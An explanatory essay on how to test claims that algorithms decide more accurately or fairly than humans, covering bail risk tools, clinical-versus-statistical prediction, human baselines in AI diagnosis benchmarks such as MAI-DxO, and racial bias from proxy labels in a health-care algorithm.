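# Verifying claims that algorithms decide more accurately or fairly than humans

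## What does it mean to say that an algorithm decides better than a human?

Courts, hospitals, car companies and armed forces use algorithms to make, or help make, decisions on which a person's life or liberty can depend. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure, from a points checklist on paper to a neural network, that turns facts about a case into a prediction or a decision. People who favour such systems usually make a *superiority claim*, which is that the algorithm decides more accurately or more fairly than the humans it would replace. Some of their opponents raise the *dignity objection*, which is that having a machine decide such matters wrongs the person affected, even if the machine errs less often.

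The objection is most familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, collected its main versions. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that such a weapon reduces its target to an object awaiting destruction, with no chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity. Peter Asaro argued that a human being must weigh the evidence before taking a life. Others rely on Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person as a mere object, though *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, questions what that principle means for these weapons. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher agreed that the weapons cause dread but pointed out that remotely controlled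 missiles can too. Heyns held that the weapons would remain wrong even if they obeyed the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, so no finding about accuracy could refute his argument.

The usual reply puts a price on the objection. This trade-off argument has three steps:

1. In some kind of decision, an algorithm makes fewer errors, or fairer ones, than the people it would replace.
2. Errors in decisions of that kind cost people their lives or their liberty.
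3. Refusing the algorithm on grounds of dignity therefore costs lives or liberty.

The argument is older than the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) answered colleagues who thought that statistical prediction degraded patients. They replied that a practitioner who prefers a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient as a means to the practitioner's own emotional ends, which Kant forbade. Heller (2023) found that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons centers on the complaint that they "are not human". *The Fetishization of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) calls it ethically problematic to reject these weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties than human soldiers.

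The argument depends on that "if", which is tested below. The case against the machines also depends on facts. Sharkey, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, thought dignity was too contested a concept to justify one on its own. She was most convinced by the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, which is a claim about accuracy that counts against them.

### Completing the claim

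"Algorithms make better bail decisions than judges" is too vague to be true or false. A claim that an algorithm decides better than humans becomes testable once it specifies six things: the task, the population of cases, the outcome that counts as right or wrong, the humans being compared, the measure of success, and the conditions under which both sides work. If any of these is missing, two people can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. For example, the same algorithm might beat hurried generalists on tidy files but lose to specialists on untidy ones.

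In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a trial that supplies the details missing from the bail claim. The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, which used only age and criminal history. The task was to choose between release on a signature and cash bail at a first hearing, and the population was 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The three outcomes were whether the person, if released without cash bail, would miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. The comparator was a judge ruling without the algorithm's advice. The main measure was the share of cases decided wrongly, and the conditions were those of real hearings.

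For violent crime, one of the three outcomes, the completed claim is that in first-arrest cases in Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment would choose wrongly between cash bail and release less often than a judge ruling without it at a real hearing. The right choice is bail for people who would commit a violent crime if released, and release for everyone else. On interim data, the claim failed because the algorithm's overall error rate for violent crime was significantly higher than the judge's. For all three outcomes, the algorithm would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge.

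A claim of greater fairness has the same six blanks, and the measure is harder to choose because common measures of fairness can conflict.

### From prediction to decision

A prediction is a probability, such as a 40 per cent chance that a defendant will miss court, whereas a decision is an act. A decision can be wrong in two ways. Setting bail for someone who would have come back anyway is a *false positive*, because the court acts against a person it should have left alone. Releasing someone who then misses court is a *false negative*, because the court fails to act when it should have. True positives and true negatives are the matching correct decisions.

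In this invented example, a judge and an algorithm each rule on the same 1,000 arrested people, 200 of whom would miss court if released without bail. This share, 20 per cent, is the *base rate*.

| | Judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (bail, would have missed court) | 100 | 160 |
| False negatives (release, missed court) | 100 | 40 |
| False positives (bail, would have appeared) | 60 | 100 |
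| True negatives (release, appeared) | 740 | 700 |
| Total errors | 160 | 140 |
| Total loss at a loss ratio of 1 | 160 | 140 |
| Total loss at a loss ratio of 3 | 280 | 340 |

The algorithm makes fewer errors in total, but comparing totals treats a needless bail order as being as bad as a missed court date, and many people would disagree. The *loss ratio* is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. A decider's total loss is the number of false negatives plus the loss ratio times the number of false positives. At a ratio of 3, the algorithm's loss is 40 + 3 × 100 = 340 and the judge's is 100 + 3 × 60 = 280, so the judge is the better decider. The judge is better at any ratio above 1.5, the point where the algorithm's 60 fewer false negatives offset its 40 extra false positives. Without a loss ratio, we can call the algorithm better only if it makes fewer errors of one kind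 and no more of the other.

The base rate can also change whether the judge or the algorithm makes fewer errors. The judge in the table releases half of those who would miss court and sets bail for 7.5 per cent of those who would appear; the algorithm's rates are 20 and 12.5 per cent. If the same rates applied to an outcome that only 50 people in 1,000 would bring about, the judge would make about 96 errors and the algorithm about 129. Releasing everybody would produce only 50 errors, so a procedure that predicts nothing would be 95 per cent accurate. Real courts face both more and less common outcomes at once, as in Dane County, where 18 per cent of cases involved a missed court date and 5 per cent a new violent crime.

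Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the loss ratios at which the judge or the algorithm would be preferable there. The judge was preferable at any ratio of 1.63 or more for missed court dates, and 0.35 or more for new violent crime. Below those values, the data did not show which was preferable. The algorithm was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

The loss ratio also determines how likely a person must be to miss court before setting bail is the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that the person will miss court and *r* the loss ratio, and assume that correct decisions carry no loss. The expected loss is *r*(1 − *p*) from setting bail and *p* from release, so bail is better only when *p* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*). That threshold is 50 per cent if *r* is 1 and 75 per cent if *r* is 3. For a person with a 40 per cent chance of missing court, bail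 is better only if *r* is below two-thirds.

Data about defendants can't determine what *r* should be. In Dane County, a separate formula turns the risk scores into a recommendation, and that formula accounts for the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, which is a matter of policy. Two deciders with identical predictions but different thresholds will make different errors, so comparing their errors partly measures a difference in values. The Public Safety Assessment's extra recommendations of needless bail may reflect a harsh threshold more than poor prediction. In the hearings where the judge ruled without its advice, the judge and the algorithm disagreed in 284 cases, and the algorithm was harsher in 195 of them. Unless the algorithm does at least as well on both kinds of error, the claim of "fewer errors" in step 1 of the trade-off argument includes a judgement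 about which errors matter.

### The origin of the general claim

Many writers treat it as settled that algorithms generally decide better than humans. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) wrote that research had "extensively shown" that statistical models predict better than humans, and the first work they cited was a book from 1954. But they immediately added that human decisions often determine whether anyone observes the true outcome.

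Its author, the psychologist Paul Meehl, distinguished two ways of combining facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks them over, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, a rule such as an equation or a table produces the answer, so the same facts always yield the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. Grove and Meehl later reported that the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one.

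The formulas were often crude. For a parole study that the state of Illinois published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable for each of 3,000 offenders. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, so even in this earliest comparison, which method was better depended on which mistake mattered more. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin gave college counsellors test scores, questionnaires and an interview with each new student, and asked them to predict first-year grades. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

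Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies comparing the two methods and found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl, who summarised the same studies earlier, counted one method as better only if its lead was at least as large as the difference between 50 and 60 per cent correct predictions. By that standard, the mechanical method did better in 64 studies (47 per cent), clinicians did better in 8 (6 per cent), and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common.

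This record is impressive, and the studies' design makes it more so. Both methods had to predict for the same people, and the formula never had more information than the clinician. In most studies it had less. The reviewers also excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict while the formula had to answer for everyone. But nearly half the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because it usually costs less, which is sensible for a hospital choosing between two procedures. Ties don't support the trade-off argument, however, because refusing the machine causes no additional deaths when human and machine err equally often and equally badly.

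The studies compared ways of combining facts that people had already gathered, often using considerable judgement. In 1941, a 30-item scale easily outdid psychiatric staff at predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy, but its items were ratings from case histories and psychiatric examinations, including whether a patient's character was more "anal" or "oral". A driverless car or an autonomous weapon has to perceive its surroundings for itself, and studies confined to health and human behaviour provide no evidence of how well it does that. The pooled results were also hit rates, correlations and similar statistics, which measure the quality of predictions more than that of decisions because they don't account for the relative harm of false positives and false negatives.

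These comparisons also do not settle when a person should overrule a formula. In Meehl's example, an equation gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he turns out to be in a hip cast with a broken leg. Anybody would discard the equation. Clinicians have often appealed to such cases. Grove and Meehl replied that if clinicians' overrides were right more often than wrong, clinicians would outscore the formulas overall, which they do not. But Grove and Meehl conceded that good overrides could be hidden among a larger number of disagreements that arise only because people weigh the same facts inconsistently from one case to the next. They knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

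Clinicians clearly outperformed formulas in only 8 of the 136 studies, which is good reason to expect a formula to predict at least as well as an expert who has the same facts, but the result still has to be measured. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple scored formula, much like the ones in Meehl's studies, and anyone relying only on those studies would have expected it to outperform the judge in Dane County.

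## Which humans is the algorithm compared with?

In Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment did worse than a judge ruling at real hearings. It might have done better when compared with a harsher or more hurried judge. The *human baseline* is the measured performance, under stated conditions, of the people the algorithm is compared with. Researchers have to choose both the people and the conditions, and those choices can determine the result.

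The trade-off argument, that refusing an algorithm leads to more deaths, holds only if whoever decides instead makes more fatal errors, so the relevant comparison is with the people who would otherwise decide. In a teaching hospital they may be a team of specialists. In a remote clinic the alternative may be one general practitioner or nobody. An Oxford study of chatbots used lay people's own efforts as its baseline. Comparing a machine with the world's best diagnostician would show whether it is superhuman, but very few patients will see that diagnostician.

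### Average, best and typical deciders

Suppose that 100 doctors each judge whether patients have a certain disease. They are right in 70 per cent of cases on average, and the best ten are right in 85 per cent. An algorithm is right in 80 per cent. Whether it "beats doctors" depends on whether a researcher compares it with the average for all 100 doctors or with the best ten.

| Human baseline | Correct (%) | Algorithm's lead (percentage points) |
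|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 70 | 10 |
| Best tenth of doctors | 85 | −5 |
| Majority vote of five average doctors who err independently | 84 | −4 |
| Majority vote of five average doctors who find the same cases hard | 72 | 8 |

The third row assumes that the doctors make mistakes independently. A majority vote of five is right when at least three of them are. If each is right with probability 0.7, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.837. An algorithm can therefore be more accurate than each of the five doctors but less accurate than their majority vote.

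Real doctors trained on similar textbooks tend to make mistakes on similar patients. The last row assumes that 60 per cent of cases are easy and each doctor gets 90 per cent of them right, while the rest are hard and each doctor gets only 40 per cent of them right. The average doctor still scores 70 per cent. The vote is now right in 99 per cent of the easy cases but only 32 per cent of the hard ones, where most of the panel is usually wrong, and its overall score is 72 per cent. We can't work out how good a panel is from its members' individual scores, so somebody has to test the panel itself.

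Average and typical performance can also differ. Suppose that 90 doctors in 100 each make 2 serious errors per 1,000 patients and the other ten each make 30, for an average of 4.8. An algorithm that makes 4 does better than the average but worse than 90 of the 100 doctors. If all the doctors see equal numbers of patients, replacing all of them with the algorithm would reduce serious errors from 4.8 to 4 per 1,000, while replacing only the worst ten would reduce them to 2.2. So an algorithm can beat the average human even when replacing all the humans is not the best way to save lives. Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers have the same problem, because the overall human crash rate includes both drunk and sober drivers.

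### Cases, information and working conditions

The humans and the algorithm should decide the same cases, since otherwise a difference in difficulty can look like a difference in skill. Whether they should also have the same information depends on the claim. The research that Meehl started compares how well humans and algorithms combine facts, so both need the same information. In Dane County, limiting the judge to the few facts the algorithm used would have tested reasoning more cleanly, but it would have measured a kind of decision that no defendant there receives.

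Time, tools and incentives matter for the same reason. Doctors at work can look things up, phone a colleague or ask the patient to come back later, and an experiment that removes those options lowers the human baseline. But doctors at work are also tired and interrupted, which they aren't in a quiet experiment, so nobody can tell in advance whether artificial conditions will favour the humans or the algorithm. Incentives are just as hard to reproduce, because a participant who misdiagnoses a case on a screen harms nobody and may be keen to move on to the next one.

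A human baseline also has two sample sizes, the number of people and the number of cases. A thousand decisions by two radiologists are good evidence of how those two perform, but weak evidence about radiologists in general. If two hundred radiologists read the same ten scans, the results may not apply to other scans, because those ten may be unusual.

Many published baselines fall short on such points. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. They used measurement theory and earlier work on testing AI to recommend how to design, carry out and report a baseline, then assessed all 115 against a checklist of these recommendations. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough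 nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI reliably, even though people often describe models as "super-human". This finding equally undermines claims that humans outperform AI, since those claims also need a good baseline.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, illustrates how to document a human baseline. Under the standard, developers who use one should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should describe the test conditions, including the resources available to participants, and any differences between the humans' test and the AI's. They should justify summarising human performance with anything other than the average or the measure they used for the model. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one was unsuitable or impracticable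 and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that the reports differed noticeably from it. The weaker areas included sample questions and details of how testers had drawn answers from the models.

A checklist like this reveals a baseline's faults but doesn't fix them. Microsoft's researchers working on diagnosis, for example, disclosed a weak baseline and later replaced it with a stronger one.

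### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) wanted a test closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam. They turned 304 consecutive cases, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles between 2017 and 2025, into interactive exercises called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

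A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because in early trials the answer "not available" had hinted that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that revealed the diagnosis. Another model grades the final answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that treatment would then be much the same as for the true diagnosis.

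The researchers also built a system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), to play the game. It has one language model take the roles of five doctors who debate the case. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one challenges the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work for consistency. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO solved between 80 and 85.5 per cent of the cases in its main configurations.

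The human baseline was 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same chat interface as the AI and could take as much time and order as many tests as they liked. They solved 19.9 per cent of their cases on average, and the best solved 41 per cent. Nori and colleagues described MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as the average generalist.

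Two differences between the AI systems' test and the physicians' matter little to this comparison. The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, whereas the headline scores for the AI cover all 304. But the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so the mismatch did not inflate their advantage. MAI-DxO imitates a panel, while each physician worked alone. But o3 with a simple prompt and no panel solved 78.6 per cent, and even GPT-4o, a weaker model, solved 49.3 per cent, more than the best physician's 41 per cent. That physician's score may itself include some luck. The physicians attempted 36 cases each on average, and if all 21 had a true accuracy of 20 per cent, chance alone would probably have lifted the top score to about a third.

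The ban on outside help was more serious. Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source. This was sensible, because the published answers were online and a search might have found them. But working doctors consult references all the time, as the researchers acknowledged. The physicians also spent only 11.8 minutes on each case. They had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as they could during the study, which gave them a reason to hurry.

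In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a new version of the work. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO solved 83.2 per cent of the 304 journal cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials solved 36.1 per cent. Of the 325 cases added from emergency department records, MAI-DxO solved 80.3 per cent and the physicians 46.8 per cent. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references solved 22 per cent of the journal cases, close to the 2025 result.

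| Cases and conditions | Physicians (%) | MAI-DxO (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, no references (2025) | 19.9 | 80–85.5 | 60–66 |
| Journal cases, no references (2026) | 22 | 83.2 | 61 |
| Journal cases, with references (2026) | 36.1 | 83.2 | 47 |
| Emergency cases (2026) | 46.8 | 80.3 | 34 |

Allowing physicians to use textbooks and online references raised their score by 14 points and closed almost a quarter of the gap. The algorithm went from being four times as accurate as the physicians to 2.3 times, entirely because the physicians scored higher. The original ratio therefore partly reflected the experiment's ban on references, not just the physicians' ability.

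Physicians with references were the better baseline, but MAI-DxO still led them by 47 points. Per 100 journal cases, the physicians got 64 wrong and MAI-DxO got 17 wrong. Grading or sample size can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The emergency cases also address some of the concern that rare diseases favour a model trained on a vast amount of text. As expected, the physicians did better on these more ordinary patients and MAI-DxO did slightly worse, but it still led by 34 points. The result doesn't depend on Microsoft's set-up either. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a separate study in *Science* in which OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases.

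Microsoft kept the same kind of human in the comparison, generalist physicians working alone. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Science* paper, points out that specialists or teams from several disciplines would normally handle such complex cases, but the experiment included no specialists. Nori and colleagues had raised this problem in 2025. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer is supposed to refer the patient to an oncologist, so a family doctor who can't name the exact tumour hasn't necessarily failed at the job. They asked whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital's worth of physicians, and left the question open.

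The benchmark can't settle this. Each journal case has a recorded diagnosis because somebody eventually reached one, so in a loose sense the profession has already scored 100 per cent, though with more time, more tests and the patient in the room. A fair contest would give a team of specialists the same opening sentences and the same Gatekeeper, then measure how often they reached the right diagnosis and at what cost. Even a panel of generalists would be informative. The 21 physicians in the first study produced 764 diagnoses, nearly 14 for each case, which is enough to take a vote on each case and score the result.

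The journal cases also included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A system that flags a possible rare disease in every patient would do well on such a test but badly in a family practice, where most headaches have no serious cause. The emergency cases are more typical, but ICT&health describes them as admission records, so they may leave out people whom doctors examined and sent home.

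Stated in full, the claim would be that MAI-DxO, in a text simulation of difficult or emergency cases, names the recorded diagnosis more often than a generalist working alone. The evidence for this is strong, and it supports the trade-off argument best in places where a lone generalist would make the final decision, such as the remote and poorly equipped clinics that Nori and colleagues had in mind. It supports the argument much less in a large hospital. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

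### Doctors who use AI

By 2026, AI could also be compared with doctors who work with an AI system. If these doctors outperform the AI alone, keeping a human in charge causes no extra deaths, and dignity and accuracy no longer conflict. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) denied that such doctors would outperform AI alone in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in August in the medical journal *JAMA*. Ezekiel Emanuel is a former White House adviser on health policy, and co-author Vinod Khosla is a technology investor.

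They argued that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five mental tasks: drawing out relevant information, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expected the gap to widen as AI improves and as doctors who rely on it lose their skills. They also argued that once AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, a human who checks its work will probably make the results worse. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical workflows by 2030.

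"Rivals or outperforms" covers both equal and better performance, but only better performance supports the trade-off argument. If doctors lose skills because they use AI, as predicted, the human baseline will also fall. Later comparisons will then show a larger advantage for AI, and part of that advantage will result from doctors' use of AI.

Two of the studies behind the essay show how much depends on which humans the algorithm is compared with, and under what conditions. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE, a conversational system from Google, with 20 primary care physicians in text conversations with actors who played patients in 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation, and the actors on 25 of 26. Conditions were the same for both, but AMIE normally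 works by typing to strangers, which doctors don't normally do. The study is therefore good evidence about text consultations but weaker evidence about in-person ones, where the doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating.

The other study, by Zeltzer and colleagues (2025), used real patients from 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. An AI system questioned each patient by chat and recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then saw the patient by video and decided on both. Other physicians rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1 per cent of visits and the treating physicians' decisions as optimal in 67.1 per cent. They rated the AI's advice as better in 20.8 per cent of visits, the treating physician's as better in 11.3 per cent, and the two as equally good in the rest.

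These physicians could see the AI's advice before they decided, but nobody recorded whether they looked at it, so the study can't show whether human supervision made care worse. The raters also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health, which developed the system, paid for the study. The sample contained only visits in which the AI had been confident enough to make a recommendation. The AI could therefore pass on a case, which Grove and Meehl's review did not allow clinicians to do. The result supports letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about, if it would be equally selective in use, but doesn't show how well it would do on the cases it declined.

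A doctor supervising an AI improves on the AI's accuracy only if the doctor resolves enough of their disagreements correctly. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases the AI is right 80 times and the doctor 70 times. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 30, where the AI is right 20 times and the doctor 10. If the doctor hears the AI's opinion and always picks the right side of a disagreement, the pair will get 90 cases right. If the doctor picks at random, they will average 75, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI in this example, the doctor must resolve more than two-thirds of the disagreements correctly. Emanuel and colleagues are in effect assuming that doctors won't manage that. This assumption is reasonable when the doctor knows nothing that the AI doesn't, but weak when the doctor can examine the patient.

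The physician Robert Wachter disagrees. Emanuel and colleagues report that in the book *A Giant Leap*, he predicted that doctors aided by AI would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". A trial that randomly assigned patients to AI alone, a doctor alone or a doctor with AI could resolve this disagreement for a given task. Even if Wachter is right, AI alone could still save lives among people who would otherwise see no one. Wachter and Emanuel have similar views on policy. In an article that Axios covered, they and Alon Bergman proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI much as governments license doctors.

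The American Medical Association objected on different grounds. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians have to stay involved because health care is delivered to people, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients might not want that even if the model made fewer mistakes, so his point is closer to the dignity objection than to a claim about accuracy. Chest pain is also an awkward example against an essay about mental tasks, since an emergency patient may need someone to put in a line or restart their heart.

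The essay's defenders have mostly argued about who should have authority. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla and a co-author accepted that doctors with AI tools may provide perfectly good care, but rejected the medical societies' rule that a doctor must always have the final say. Khosla disclosed a financial interest in a primary care company, co-founded by Khosla's son, whose doctors oversee AI assistants. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing a wider role for AI delays necessary conversations about how to use and pay for it. Neither reply adds evidence that AI alone does better than a doctor who uses it well. The physician Vinay Prasad, who described colleagues' reaction to the essay as "fierce", thought its central claim was entirely possible.

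In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites medicine's decades of trying to measure and improve its own quality as a reason for caution. Doctors traditionally assess care by its structure (the resources available), its process (what clinicians do) and its outcomes (what happens to the patient). The AMIE and Cedars-Sinai studies both measured process, using expert ratings of a consultation or a recommendation. Neither could show whether anyone's health improved, and the patients in the AMIE study were actors.

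## Does the recorded outcome measure what matters?

Comparing an algorithm's decisions with a human's requires a standard for scoring both, and the ideal standard is often unavailable. A *proxy label* is a recorded outcome used in place of the outcome that matters. The Cedars-Sinai study, for example, used physicians' ratings as a proxy for patients' health.

A recorded outcome used as a proxy can mislead in three main ways. It may measure something else, as when a hospital uses medical bills to judge how ill its patients are. It may come from the institution whose decisions are in question, as when police record arrests or an army decides which of the people it killed were combatants. Or it may be other people's opinion, such as an expert panel's diagnosis or a court's ruling.

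### Medical costs in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for consideration. The hospital also asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients above the 55th percentile.

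The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year, and hospitals treated the result as a measure of need. It predicted costs well for both groups in the study, 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

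Their health was much less equal. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicted cost accurately underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that keep people from getting care, including transport, competing demands from work and children, and distrust between Black patients and the health system.

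The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. People who see doctors less often will have fewer illnesses on record, so the count may have understated the gap. The researchers also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's diagnosis, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

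To estimate the effect on access to the programme, the researchers simulated repeatedly replacing a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

In a separate experiment, they built three new algorithms from the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients to whom each algorithm gave the highest risk scores.

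| Target | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. A hospital that judged the three algorithms by how well they predicted cost would have chosen the one trained to predict cost.

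The study also allows a rough comparison with human judgement. The patients the hospital actually enrolled, 1.3 per cent of the sample, had 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions, and 19.2 per cent of them were Black. Filling the same number of places by highest predicted cost would have changed those figures to 4.7 and 17.2 per cent, and filling them by worst predicted health would have changed them to 7.6 and 29.2 per cent. So even an algorithm that predicted cost, the wrong target, would have selected sicker patients than the hospital did, though slightly fewer Black patients, and one that predicted health would have improved on both. The comparison is rough because eligibility rules limited whom doctors could enrol, and doctors may have looked for patients who would benefit instead of those with the most diagnoses. But the doctors did little to correct the bias. The group they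 enrolled was 19.2 per cent Black, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 18.3 per cent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This is good evidence that a better label can remove most of such a bias, though it doesn't show how patients fared afterwards. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses this case as its example of label bias and tells developers to ask whether their target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. But *Evaluating Algorithmic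 Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* points out that the field has no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking algorithms already in use.

### Arrests in place of crimes

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that other researchers devised while studying child welfare. Evaluators imagine that a model could predict the proxy label perfectly, then ask what would still be wrong.

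In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each contain 200 offenders. Police arrest 100 offenders in the first group, 50 in the second, and no innocent people in either. An algorithm perfectly predicts who will be arrested, and a judge perfectly predicts who will offend.

| | Algorithm | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged in the first group | 100 | 200 |
| People flagged in the second group | 50 | 200 |
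| Accuracy measured against arrests (%) | 100 | 87.5 |
| Offenders missed in the first group | 100 | 0 |
| Offenders missed in the second group | 150 | 0 |
| Accuracy measured against offending (%) | 87.5 | 100 |

The algorithm's perfect score at predicting arrests doesn't show that it would beat a judge who was trying to predict offending. The judge made no mistakes about who offended, but scoring those predictions against arrests would count the 250 offenders whom police never caught as false positives. The algorithm also makes the first group look twice as dangerous as the second, although both contain the same number of offenders.

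Courts record who misses a hearing, so a claim about missed court dates, like one of those in Dane County, needs no proxy. Claims about new crimes usually need one, such as arrests. Arrest records at least provide some evidence about defendants the court releases, but the outcome is missing altogether for those it detains.

### When both sides face the same faulty record

Defenders of algorithms can reply that researchers score humans against the same faulty records. When a judge and an algorithm are scored against the same arrests, errors in the record sometimes affect both equally and leave the comparison fair.

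Suppose a judge and an algorithm each flag 200 people from the same two groups. The judge flags 100 in each group, and 80 of the 100 in each group are offenders. The algorithm flags 200 in the first group and nobody in the second, and 140 of those 200 are offenders. The judge has found more offenders, 160 compared with 140, but the recorded outcomes may not show it.

| | Judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
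| Offenders among those flagged | 160 | 140 |
| Arrests among those flagged, if police arrest half of the offenders in both groups | 80 | 70 |
| Arrests among those flagged, if police arrest half in the first group and a quarter in the second | 60 | 70 |

If police are equally likely to catch offenders in both groups, the judge still does better than the algorithm, although the lead shrinks from 20 to 10. If police are more likely to catch offenders in one group, the algorithm appears to do better.

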